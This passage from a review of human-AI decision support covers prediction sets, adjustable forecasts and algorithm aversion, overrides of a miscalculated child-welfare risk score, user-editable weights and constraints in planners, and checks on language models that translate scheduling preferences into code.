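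Designers can build such sets with *conformal prediction*. They run the classifier on calibration examples whose correct labels they know, and score each example as one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. They then pick a cutoff from these scores. The set for a new example contains every label whose score, computed the same way, is at or below the cutoff.

Suppose there are 19 calibration photos and the designers accept an error rate of 10 percent. The rule multiplies 90 percent by 20 (one more than the number of photos), so the cutoff is the 18th-smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new photo, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, "dog" 0.30 and "bear" 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other labels.

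| Error rate | Cutoff | Lowest probability included | Prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16th-smallest score, say 0.60 | 0.40 | cat |
| 10% | 18th-smallest score, say 0.85 | 0.15 | cat, dog |
| 5% | 19th-smallest score, say 0.92 | 0.08 | cat, dog, bear |

If the photo shows a bear, a user who has to choose from the 10 percent set cannot get it right, because the set doesn't include "bear". The error rate is a long-run average over photos like those in the calibration sample, so it doesn't give the chance of error for this particular photo. With only 19 calibration photos, the true rate could also easily differ from 10 percent.

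Designers therefore face a trade-off, because lowering the error rate produces sets that omit the right label less often but contain more labels for the user to confuse. If users must choose from the set, their accuracy is the share of sets that contain the right label multiplied by how often they then pick it. For example, if a user is right 76 percent of the time without help and 10 percent of the sets omit the right label, the user must pick correctly from about 84 percent of the remaining sets to match their unaided accuracy.

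Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether the restriction helps. They had 2,751 online workers label 1,200 photos of objects and animals, to which earlier researchers had added visual noise, using 16 possible labels such as bear, oven and truck. People working alone were right 76.0 percent of the time and the classifier 84.8 percent. In the *strict* version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. The *lenient* version added an "Other" option, which let them pick a label from outside the set. Participants gave 194,407 answers, enough to cover every set that the classifier could produce for each photo with a fixed calibration sample of 120.

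Participants using the strict version were more accurate at every error rate where the system was competitive. At very high error rates, accuracy became similar in the two versions because many sets were empty, and both versions then let people choose from all 16 labels.

A lenient interface helps when users find the right label outside a set that omits it, and hurts when they choose outside a set that contains it. To explain their result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that users of the lenient version succeeded with a set that lacked the right label less often than they failed with a set that contained it. This fits the explanation but doesn't quite establish it, because the failures include people who picked a wrong label from inside the set, as users of the strict version also do. A more direct test would look only at answers from outside the set, and compare how many were correct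 with how many passed over a correct label in the set.

The participants also saw only the picture that the classifier saw. A physician may know something about the patient that the program doesn't, which would make choosing an answer outside the set more worthwhile. The researchers note that they tested only one task and call for studies with domain experts such as doctors.

No participant could set the error rate. The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds the best rate by trying several and measuring how often people answer correctly. It learns quickly because each answer provides evidence about many error rates, on the assumption that someone who misses the right label in a short list would also have missed it in a longer one. The data broadly supported this assumption. Except on easy photos, people did better with shorter lists, provided that the right label was included. Participants'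 combined answers influenced how short the lists were, but an individual who suspected that a list was too short could not lengthen it.

An improvement in average accuracy can also hide cases that the restriction made worse. Suppose a user would label 760 of 1,000 photos correctly alone and 860 with the strict interface. The net gain of 100 might consist of 130 photos the user newly gets right and 30 the user newly gets wrong. In those 30 cases, the user knew the answer but the interface did not accept it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm* and provide a method that keeps its frequency below a limit set in advance. Using human answers from two studies, they found a trade-off between improving accuracy and limiting harm. Gaining 130 correct labels and losing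 30 is a good exchange for photos of animals, but a similar exchange would be harder to defend to a patient whose physician had the right diagnosis and could not enter it.

### Adjusting an answer within limits

Prediction sets restrict people who might otherwise ignore good advice. Another approach is to make the advice more acceptable by letting people change it. *Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms them, especially after they have seen it make a mistake, and it leads to underreliance.

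In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) suspected that people reject algorithms partly because they can't intervene. People in their earlier work tended to believe that algorithms are better at weighing information consistently but humans are better at spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this may refuse an algorithm that is good on average because they expect it to go wrong in a particular case and know they won't be able to stop it.

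In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentiles that 20 real high school students had scored on a math test, given nine facts about each student. A statistical model had the same facts, and the participants knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more for accurate forecasts. Before starting, most of them had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

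As published, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* has three studies. The figures here come from a longer draft with four, and the numbering follows the draft.

| Study | Task and participants | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Students' math percentiles, 288 in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (every forecast by up to 10 points); 73% (10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount) |
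| 2 | U.S. states ranked by airline passengers, 1,040 online | 47% | 75% (every forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (10 of the 20 by any amount) |
| 3 | Students' math percentiles, 816 online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 points); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

The most surprising result is from the third study, in which a model that participants could adjust by up to two points was about as popular as one they could adjust by up to ten. Two points can remove only a little of an error that averages 17.5, so participants with the two-point limit gained mostly a feeling of control. Those who could move each forecast by up to ten points moved it by an average of only five.

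Letting people adjust the model's forecasts improved accuracy mainly because more people then used the model. In the fourth study, people who used their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, people who used the unaltered model by 18.2, and people who could adjust it by up to ten points by 17.9. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Applying these errors to the first study gives an average error of 22.5 percentiles if 32 percent of people use the unaltered model and 19.5 if 76 percent use the adjustable one. More than nine-tenths of that improvement would remain if the 76 percent never changed a forecast. This calculation is rough because people in the fourth study chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill.

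The type of limit also affected accuracy. In the second study, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than people offered the fixed model, although far more of them chose to use the model. They made larger changes, which often made the forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore favored limiting the size of adjustments over limiting their number.

Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also affected what people thought of the model later. In the fourth study, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten rounds, while others could adjust them. All of them then saw how far off they had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among those who had been able to adjust, 30 percent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of the others. Perhaps trying to improve the forecasts taught them how hard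 the task was. They may also have liked the process better and credited the model.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a different task and tested whether showing people how the model worked would also make them more willing to use it. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. Some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could change each one by up to 50, and some could change them freely. Half of the groups also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the prediction. As in the earlier experiment, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The graphs had a smaller effect than the researchers expected,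 and the effect was not statistically significant.

In the same study, 68 people predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because over only 20 predictions, some people who made small random changes to the model's answers would also be more accurate than the model.

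### Control over the outcome or over the process

Adjusting a forecast gives the user *outcome control*, a say in what happens to the model's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compares this with *process control*, in which users help determine how the model is built. Participants, recruited through two online platforms, could choose which type of algorithm the researchers trained or which input factors it used.

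Letting people choose the algorithm reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change the inputs did not. Giving people both outcome control and process control worked no better than giving them only one. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people want some control but are not very sensitive to how much, and is hard to explain if they want as much influence as possible. It remains puzzling that choosing the algorithm helped when changing the inputs did not, because ordinary users are more likely to have a sensible opinion about which facts matter than about which algorithm to train.

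The attempt to replicate the original finding on outcome control only partly succeeded. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the work, discusses how hard it is to replicate such studies with online workers. The successful replication with bicycle rentals makes the effect more credible, but its size probably depends on who takes part.

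These experiments measure willingness to use the model. That is a good proxy for better decisions only if the model performs better than its users, as it did here. If the model had a serious fault, letting people adjust its answers only slightly would make them more willing to use those answers but keep them from correcting the fault.

Letting users choose a forecasting model may protect against some bad models. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people don't always choose the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. After choosing, they can also be more satisfied and make fewer changes to the forecasts.

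### Large and small adjustments in companies

In the laboratory, the model and the forecasters had nearly the same information. Company forecasters may have information that the model lacks, such as a promotion next month or a customer who is about to leave. Dietvorst and colleagues describe a study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) in which experts in supply-chain companies adjusted algorithms' forecasts. The experts' large adjustments reduced the error, but they also made small, unnecessary adjustments that did not help.

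This is probably because people make large adjustments for a specific reason, whereas small ones often come from a feeling that the number looks a bit high or low. Suppose a program forecasts sales of 1,000 units, and the forecaster knows of a promotion that will add 400. With a 10 percent limit, the forecaster can enter at most 1,100, which is 300 units too low. The same limit allows a change from 1,000 to 1,030 for no particular reason. For these companies, the limit that worked best in the laboratory would block helpful adjustments without preventing unhelpful ones.

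Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that such companies might instead let forecasters make a limited number of adjustments of any size. This rule did not improve accuracy in their second study, but the participants had little information that the model lacked, so their large changes were mostly guesses. Before choosing a limit, a designer needs to find out how often users have important information that the program lacks, and how much that information changes the answer.

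### Overriding a wrong risk score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse the agency should investigate ("screen in"). A computer fault caused the agency to show these workers wrong scores, which gave the researchers an unusual opportunity to study overrides in a real workplace.

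In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using administrative records. One statistical model estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the probability of a further call about the child. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decline to investigate, but needs a supervisor's approval.

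The fault caused some database queries to wrongly return zero, and the tool calculated its scores from these values. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and recalculated scores. They left out cases that the law required the agency to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals.

The workers did use the tool. Among cases whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards. The overall share of cases investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because staffing limits how many the agency can investigate.

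The workers also used their own judgment about the score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score qualified for the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. In the same range of displayed scores, the agency later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

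Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. The difference shows some ability to recognize mistaken labels. Some investigations of mislabeled cases may have been justified, since a case can just miss the threshold for the label and still be serious. In other cases, the need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from overriding the label. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no comparably clear response to overestimates.

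The workers may not have needed to detect the errors, because they had listened to the call and could open the administrative records, where the correct information was still available. A worker who read that a family had a long history with the agency would have considered the case serious whatever the score was. This is better described as independent judgement than as error detection, and it depends on the worker looking at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

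Another limitation, unavoidable in a retrospective study, is that the recalculated score is only an estimate of risk, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. Nobody varied the interface, so the researchers cannot tell which feature of the workplace made the overrides possible. The tool showed neither an explanation nor the values behind the score. Showing them might have revealed the zeros, but it might also have convinced workers that they didn't need to open the records.

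Even the successful overrides corrected only one decision at a time. A worker who investigated a family despite a low score did not fix the faulty query, so the tool calculated the next family's score from the same kind of wrong data.

### The dispute over override rights

The argument against letting users override a good system is mostly arithmetic. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, written by Lehner, Mullin and Cohen in the era of expert systems, makes this argument with a version of the joint-accuracy formula. In their example, the aid is right 70 percent of the time and a user working alone is right 60 percent of the time. The user reads the advice and accepts half of it, but can't tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40 percent of the time. Together they are right in 0.5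 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55 percent of cases, less often than either alone.

Suppose the user can partly distinguish right advice from wrong, and accepts 70 percent of the right advice and 30 percent of the wrong advice. Joint accuracy then rises to 66 percent, which is better than the user alone but still worse than the aid. Even if the user rejected every wrong answer, but still rejected 30 percent of the right ones, the pair would reach only 69.4 percent, still below the aid. As in the earlier formula example, a better aid makes the loss larger. If the aid is right 90 percent of the time, a user with the original acceptance rates brings accuracy down to 77 percent.

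Some of the experiments fit this pattern. In the fourth forecasting study, people randomly assigned to a group that could freely change the model's forecasts made significantly larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged. The lenient prediction sets also led to lower accuracy than the strict ones. In both experiments, the computer was better than the average participant, and the participants had little extra information.

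In Lehner and colleagues' example, the user, the aid or both would be right in 88 percent of cases if their errors were independent, so users could gain a lot from knowing which to believe. The researchers did not conclude that users should always obey the aid. They suggested teaching users how it works, or having it flag cases where it lacks data or where a small change would alter its advice.

They also described a user who decides whether to consult the aid before seeing its answer. This user solves the problems they feel sure of and accepts the aid's answer on the rest. If the user alone is right 60 percent of the time and the aid 70 percent, as before, and the user can predict with 70 percent accuracy whether they will solve a problem, the pair is right in 74 percent of cases. The user never has to judge the aid's advice and loses no time rejecting it. But this again assumes that the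 two make independent errors. If the aid can solve every problem the user can, the pair cannot do better than the aid's 70 percent.

The most common defense of overrides is that users have information the model lacks. The hotline workers and the company forecasters both had such information, and their overrides and large adjustments often improved the outcome. The argument is strong when users have such information, but much weaker when they override on a hunch. One could ask users to state what information they have that the computer lacks, though people can invent a reason for a hunch.

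Another reply is that accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose that in 1,000 hotline calls, workers override the tool 11 times to order an investigation. One override finds a child in danger, and the other ten lead to unnecessary investigations. Accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, but anyone who considers missing that child more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary investigation should still approve of the overrides. A critic can answer that designers should build this preference into the tool by lowering the score at which it recommends an investigation. That works if each kind of error does about the same harm in every case, but less well if the harm depends on facts the score leaves out. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers have to consider more than risk, including recent investigations and the agency's resources.

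The remaining reply is that a person should be responsible for the decision. A family facing an investigation can reasonably expect a person to explain the decision and be able to reverse it, and laws may require this regardless of its effect on average accuracy. Responsibility may also make people more careful, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced people's tendency to follow wrong automated advice. But it does not give them the information they need to recognize a wrong score. The hotline workers could defend an override by pointing to the call and the records, while a worker who saw only the score would have to answer for the decision with no basis for judging whether to change it.

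## Modifying the assumptions, constraints and weights the computer reasons from

The hotline workers could override a score that came from a false zero, but they could not replace the zero with the family's real record and have the tool recalculate the score. Other interfaces allow this kind of correction. For example, a pilot who enters the storm's current position gets a new route that avoids the storm and still keeps the fuel reserve.

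### Constraints, soft rules and weights

Users can change several kinds of premise, and each affects the answer differently.

| Premise | Example | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | The storm is 60 miles farther east | Determines how each route scores and which routes are possible |
| Hard constraint | Stay 40 miles from any storm cell | Removes every route that breaks it, however good the route is otherwise |
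| Soft rule | Avoid busy airspace if possible | Counts against a route that breaks it, or applies only while the user has it switched on |
| Weight | Safety matters twice as much as time | Sets how much of one advantage makes up for a lack of another |

A user may also change the goal, for instance from saving fuel to arriving early. In a planner that adds up weighted scores, this means moving the weight from fuel use to arrival time.

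Suppose a planner scores routes from 0 to 1 on time and safety. Route North gets 0.9 for time and 0.5 for safety, and Route South gets 0.6 and 0.8. The pilot sets a weight *w* on time, and the rest goes to safety:

score = *w* × time + (1 − *w*) × safety

North's score is then 0.5 + 0.4*w* and South's is 0.8 − 0.2*w*. Both score 0.7 at *w* = 0.5. South scores higher below that weight and North above it. The table also includes a compromise, Route Middle, with 0.7 for time and 0.6 for safety.

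| Weight on time | North | Middle | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Middle is faster than South and safer than North, but it doesn't win at any weight, so a pilot who wants a compromise will never see it by moving the slider. A hard constraint can make Middle win. If the pilot requires a safety score of at least 0.6, North drops out, and Middle beats South whenever *w* is above two-thirds.

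A soft rule has a weaker effect. If North crosses busy airspace and the rule lowers its score by 0.1, North still leads at *w* = 0.7, by 0.68 to 0.66. At *w* = 0.6, the same penalty puts South ahead.

All of these controls work on attributes that the designer included. Suppose South's safety score is 0.8 only if the storm stays where the forecast puts it, and falls to 0.2 if the storm drifts 30 miles. North's is 0.5 either way. If drift is as likely as not, South's average safety is also 0.5, and North is faster, so North is the better choice for anyone who cares about time at all. But a planner that scores only the forecast position will recommend South at every weight below 0.5. A pilot who worries about drift would probably raise the weight on safety, which favors the fragile route even more. (The 1994 flight planner's constraint tool had the same fault, since stricter weather limits returned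 the riskier route.)

The pilot could still get North by overstating how much time matters. North would be the right route, but the setting would misrepresent the pilot's priorities and might be wrong for the next storm. No value of *w* represents doubt about the forecast, so to act on that doubt directly, the pilot would need another attribute, such as each route's safety if the storm moves.

### Weasel: switching assumptions on and off

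Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's *Weasel* describes a military planning aid that lets users switch assumed rules of enemy behavior on and off. Intelligence analysts use it to work out how an enemy might arrange its forces. The researchers had watched analysts do this by hand and found that even experts overlooked possibilities, because it was hard to go through every combination while keeping all the constraints in mind. Some analysts also became fixed on an assumption they had never stated, and forgot to question it when the situation changed.

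Weasel represents the terrain as corridors that troops can move through, crossed by lines where a force would tend to defend. A possible enemy plan places each unit where a corridor meets a line and assigns it to defend, delay the attacker or wait in reserve. The analyst first enters what the intelligence suggests, such as how far the enemy has advanced and which corridor holds its main defense. A companion program can supply these hypotheses with probabilities. The analyst then specifies whether the enemy is attacking or defending and which units it has.

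The same screen has tick-boxes for three soft rules: the enemy will not leave a defending unit alone in a corridor, will not leave a delaying unit alone in one, and will cover every corridor. Ticking a box makes the rule binding for that run. In the researchers' example, the analyst unticks the first rule and keeps the other two, and Weasel lists the six arrangements that fit. The analyst can drag units to new positions, or change an assumption and see how the list changes. The analyst then picks some arrangements, usually three to six, for another program that plans how to use friendly forces against them.

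A separate screen lists the hard rules, for example that the leading unit in a corridor must be a defending or delaying one. Users can read these rules but can't switch them off. Each is either a definition or a habit that an enemy could not change without endangering the unit or retraining it. Hayes and colleagues acknowledged that few rules in any field are truly fixed, but they kept these locked for now because users might change one by accident and it was unclear who should have permission to change them.

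This design lets analysts investigate why an arrangement they expected is missing from the list. Weasel generates every arrangement that fits the settings, so a missing one must conflict with one of them. The analyst can look for the rule responsible and untick it, or at least read it if it is locked. Weasel doesn't search for dangerous but unlikely arrangements, however, because it would have to go beyond the analyst's assumptions to find them.

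### Did Weasel improve the analysts' plans?

Hayes and colleagues tested Weasel with nine Army and nine Air Force participants. The five with at least six years of experience counted as experts, and the other 13 as intermediates. Each participant worked on three scenarios. Weasel produced eight arrangements for the first scenario, which was difficult, and two for the second, which was easy. For the third, it produced an incomplete set of four that left out every case in which the enemy protected all the approaches.

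Each participant also used three methods, one per scenario, in an order that varied between people:

- Write a set of arrangements by hand, then see Weasel's set and choose one set or the other.
- Write a set by hand, then see Weasel's and revise the first set if desired.
- See Weasel's set first, then write one.

Two evaluators with Army experience scored every set from 1 to 10. They agreed closely, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99.

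Weasel raised average solution quality (*p* = 0.018). The gain was significant for intermediates (*p* = 0.0002) but not for experts (*p* = 0.251), although five experts are too few to rule out a useful benefit. Experts had done significantly better than intermediates by hand, but the difference was no longer significant with Weasel.

The incomplete set in the third scenario did not lower average quality. Although the evaluators gave Weasel's own set a very poor score, participants scored slightly, but not significantly, higher with Weasel than without it (*p* = 0.51). Most participants evidently supplied what was missing. But five repeated Weasel's omission (three, according to one sentence in the paper), while only one had made it when working by hand. Three of the five were experts, so experience did not appear to prevent the error.

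Hayes and colleagues hoped, from their reading of the flight-planning research, that people would copy fewer of the computer's mistakes if they worked on the problem before seeing its answer. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had written their own set first. The researchers concluded that the order had not helped, but the count gives almost no evidence either way. Two of the three methods had people write first, so about two-thirds of the copiers should come from those methods even if order made no difference. In that case, at least four of five copiers would come from those methods about 46 percent of the time. The first method also made people accept or reject Weasel's set as a whole, so anyone who preferred it had to accept the omission too.

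The researchers suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than the single risky route in the flight study. This seems plausible, because a user can add to a list without giving up anything already on it, whereas rejecting a route means finding another. They advise training people to treat such programs as fallible sources of suggestions.

Hayes and colleagues did not test Weasel's most distinctive feature, the ability to switch soft rules on and off, and left its effect to future research. Their experiment compared work with and without the computer's arrangements, and participants received a printed list of the hard rules. The results therefore support giving intermediates a systematic list of possibilities, but it is unknown whether the tick-boxes would have led anyone to discover the omission.

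### Correcting the features a learned model relies on

Weasel's designers wrote its rules in the analysts' vocabulary. A program that learns from examples has no such rules to display, so its designer has to find something in the model that users can understand and change. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, did this for a program that sorts messages into folders. In *explanatory debugging*, the program shows which features led to a prediction, and the user corrects them in the same display.

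Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball. For each sport it started with the share of labeled messages in that folder, then multiplied by the probability of each word in the new message:

probability of a word = (its virtual count + its actual count) / (all virtual counts + all actual counts)

The actual counts come from the labeled messages. The virtual counts normally equal 1 for each word, so that a word that has never appeared in a folder doesn't reduce the whole product to zero. EluciDebug let users change the virtual counts by dragging a bar for each word and sport.

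Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur a total of 40 times in each folder, and "ice" occurs once in each. The probability of "ice" is (1 + 1)/(10 + 40) = 0.04 for both sports, so the word favors neither. If a user raises the hockey bar for "ice" until its virtual count goes from 1 to 11, its hockey probability becomes (11 + 1)/(20 + 40) = 0.2, and each "ice" in a message now multiplies the odds of hockey by five. The same change lowers the hockey probability of the other nine words by a sixth, which the user may not have intended.

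Kulesza and colleagues wanted users to be able to see and reverse such effects. Arrows showed how each prediction's confidence had changed, a gray background marked messages that had switched folders, and an undo button restored any earlier state. The program also rescaled the virtual counts as users labeled more messages, so that their corrections would not lose influence.

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version that showed no explanations and let them correct the classifier only by labeling messages. Everyone started with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

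| | Could edit words | Could only label messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages labeled, average | 47 | 182 |
| Accuracy (F1) with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy (F1) with every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. People who could edit words trained a better classifier in the half hour than the other group, and each of their actions improved it about twice as much. They also understood it 52 percent better, mostly because they learned that it could use words with no obvious link to either topic. Few people in either group realized that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions, although the full prototype showed these numbers in a chart.

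The third row of the table complicates the result. EluciDebug started with only ten words to keep the display from overwhelming users. When the researchers later retrained the classifiers on all the words, those of participants who had only labeled messages performed better, largely because these participants had labeled nearly four times as many messages as those who could also edit. A model small enough to edit may therefore be less accurate than one with too many features to show. Editing works better when examples are scarce, or when the user knows something the examples don't yet contain, such as the name of a new project.

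EluciDebug also limited its users to what the designer had modeled. It gave a word the same weight in every message, so they could not make "shutout" count toward hockey in messages that mentioned a goalie and toward baseball in those that mentioned a pitcher.

### From spoken preferences to constraints

Tick-boxes and sliders work when the designer can predict what people will want to change, but people's preferences are often too varied for that. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) asked 64 employees of a technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled. The 211 preferences they recorded included a gap between meetings, a school pickup and a day of preparation beforehand. Much of this information was missing from the calendars, and no practical form would have had fields for all of it.

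The researchers built MeetMate, in which a language model translates such requests into constraints and a conventional program searches for the best time. The user fills in the attendees and the length of the meeting, receives a suggestion, and then types what is wrong with it. The translation has several steps:

1. The language model decides whether the message calls for a new constraint, the removal of one, a change in priority, a reply or a new suggestion.
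2. If the message contains a new constraint, the model checks whether the available data can support it. MeetMate has no weather data, so it should turn down a request to meet on a sunny day.
3. The model writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any candidate time.
4. The program adds the function to a ranked list. In one example, a preference introduced by "need" goes to the top and the same preference with "if possible" goes to fourth place.
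5. The search program scores every candidate time by the constraints it satisfies and returns the best.

The ranking treats the preferences as soft rules in strict order, so each one outweighs all the lower ones combined. With three preferences, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would have the same effect, because a time that meets only the first preference scores 4, while a time that meets only the other two scores 3. The user doesn't have to choose numbers, but also can't specify that two minor preferences together outweigh a major one.

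Lawless and colleagues tested the translation on requests based on the diaries. With GPT-4 and a step that first simplified the wording, 97 percent of the functions ran. Of the times these functions accepted, 95.8 percent met the preference, and the functions accepted 94.0 percent of all the times that met it. The check on whether the data could support a request was right in only about 80 percent of cases.

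Ten people then used MeetMate, running on the older GPT-3, for scheduling tasks that the researchers deliberately made difficult. The researchers counted 14 errors by the language model. The last column of the table below lists possible ways to expose each kind of error.

| Error | Count | Example | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty code | 6 | "After 11am" became before 11 | A calendar with the excluded hours shaded |
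| Different meaning of a word | 2 | "Afternoon" covered any meeting ending after noon, but the user meant starting after 1 | The exact hours, stated next to the request |
| Wrong judgment of what the data allow | 3 | Refused "2-3pm this week because its sunny" for lack of weather data, though the hours alone were enough | The reason for the refusal |
| Part of a request ignored | 2 | Changed who was optional but not the day | A list of the active constraints |
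| Wrong action | 1 | A request to move the start time raised the priority of a colleague's attendance | The ranked list, with the latest change marked |

Participants saw neither the code nor the ranked list. When the model reversed the inequality in a "within 24 hours" request, one participant came up with a different theory of how the program counted time. Others could not tell whether MeetMate had misunderstood them or was unable to do what they asked, so they reworded requests that it could not handle. The explanations did not reliably help, because a language model wrote them from the list of preferences that the code judged each meeting time to satisfy. If a faulty function for "after 11" accepted a 9 o'clock meeting, the explanation could describe that meeting as after 11.

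### Current translators and how users can check them

Later systems keep the same division of labor. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) reports that language models were unreliable at solving optimization problems by themselves but effective at translating constraints and preferences for a solver program. *ParetoChat* (2026) lists other uses for language models in such systems, including explaining the solver's output and asking users about their preferences.

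*LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the language model has to translate. In its trip planner, the model suggests sights, scores them from 0 to 10 against the traveler's stated interests and estimates how long each visit takes. The traveler enters the total time available, and a map service supplies the travel times. If the model misreads a remark about museums, the choice of sights may suffer, but the time limit stays as the traveler set it. Twelve people rated the planner as more efficient and easier than a combination of Google Maps, web search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet. Those ratings measure how the planning felt, not whether the scores matched what the travelers wanted.

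Natural language can make a system appear more flexible than it is. *CRAFT* (2026) points out that when a language model only converts requests into a fixed format, the program behind it still supports the same constraints. A pilot could tell such a planner to "be careful about the forecast", and the language model might raise the weight on safety, which is the wrong change in the two-route example. Alternatively, the model can write new code, as in MeetMate, so users can add constraints that the designer never listed. These constraints still depend on the data available, and the user has more to check.

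Showing which numbers the model made up can help users check its work. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) uses a language model to turn a description into code and record every number it had to guess. The program compares the numbers in the code with those in the text, and varies each guess to measure its effect on the solution. It then prompts the user about the guesses, starting with those that seem most important and uncertain, and solves the problem again after each answer. In scheduling, this method would probably catch the misunderstanding about "afternoon", because the user never typed "12". It would miss the reversed inequality, since the 11 in the code matches the 11 in the request.

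Their test used 1,723 problems with some numbers hidden and a simulated user who always gave the correct value when asked. The final result matched the reference answer in 27.0 to 87.6 percent of cases, depending on the collection of problems, after an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions. A weaker translation model lowered the match rate by 28 to 55 percentage points on the collections where the researchers report this comparison. Supplying the missing numbers is evidently not enough if the rest of the translation is wrong. Real users would add further errors because they may not know the value either.

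*VeriSimpl* (2026) describes an automatic check for structural errors in the translation. The check simplifies the problem, runs the translated program on the simpler version, and compares the output with what a language model infers from the original description. For a meeting after 11, it might test whether 10 o'clock is acceptable. This would catch the reversed inequality but might miss a misunderstanding about "afternoon", because the language model could misread the word the same way both times.

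Only the user can say what they meant by "afternoon." Few users can read Python, but most can judge examples near the boundary. An interface could display "starts at 1:00 or later" and show that 12:30 is excluded and 1:00 is allowed. It should get these examples by running the code, because a restatement based on the request would look right even if the code were wrong. Lawless and colleagues called for accessible ways to find and correct such errors, but did not test any.

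### Tuning until the answer fits

One objection to giving users this much control is that they can adjust the weights until the computer recommends what they already wanted. A pilot who wants to go north can set *w* to 0.4, see South recommended, move the slider to 0.55 and report that the computer recommends North. The recommendation is then worth nothing as a second opinion, because the pilot chose the weight to produce it. This may be worse than an open override, which at least leaves a record that the pilot rejected the computer's recommendation.

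People do change their stated preferences after seeing the options, but not always for this reason. One MeetMate user insisted throughout the session on the first time when everyone required was available, but then refused a late slot, saying the workday had started at 7 a.m. The user had discovered a preference that the earlier rule left out, so changing the rule was the right response. Lawless and colleagues regard such changes as a normal part of deciding and designed MeetMate to accommodate them.

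They also cite research showing that people tend to raise the importance of attributes on which their chosen option does well, and lower the importance of attributes associated with the options they rejected. Users move the slider the same way whether they are learning or rationalizing a choice, so a record of the settings is not enough to tell which they were doing.

The studies in this section cannot show how often users tune settings to get a preferred answer. Kulesza and colleagues told people to make the classifier accurate and measured the result against known labels, so participants had no reason beyond accuracy to want a particular message in the hockey folder. Hayes and colleagues didn't test the tick-boxes, and MeetMate's users were scheduling meetings for a fictitious company. To measure how often this happens, an experiment would have to give some participants a stake in one of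 the answers and compare their final settings with those of participants who had none.

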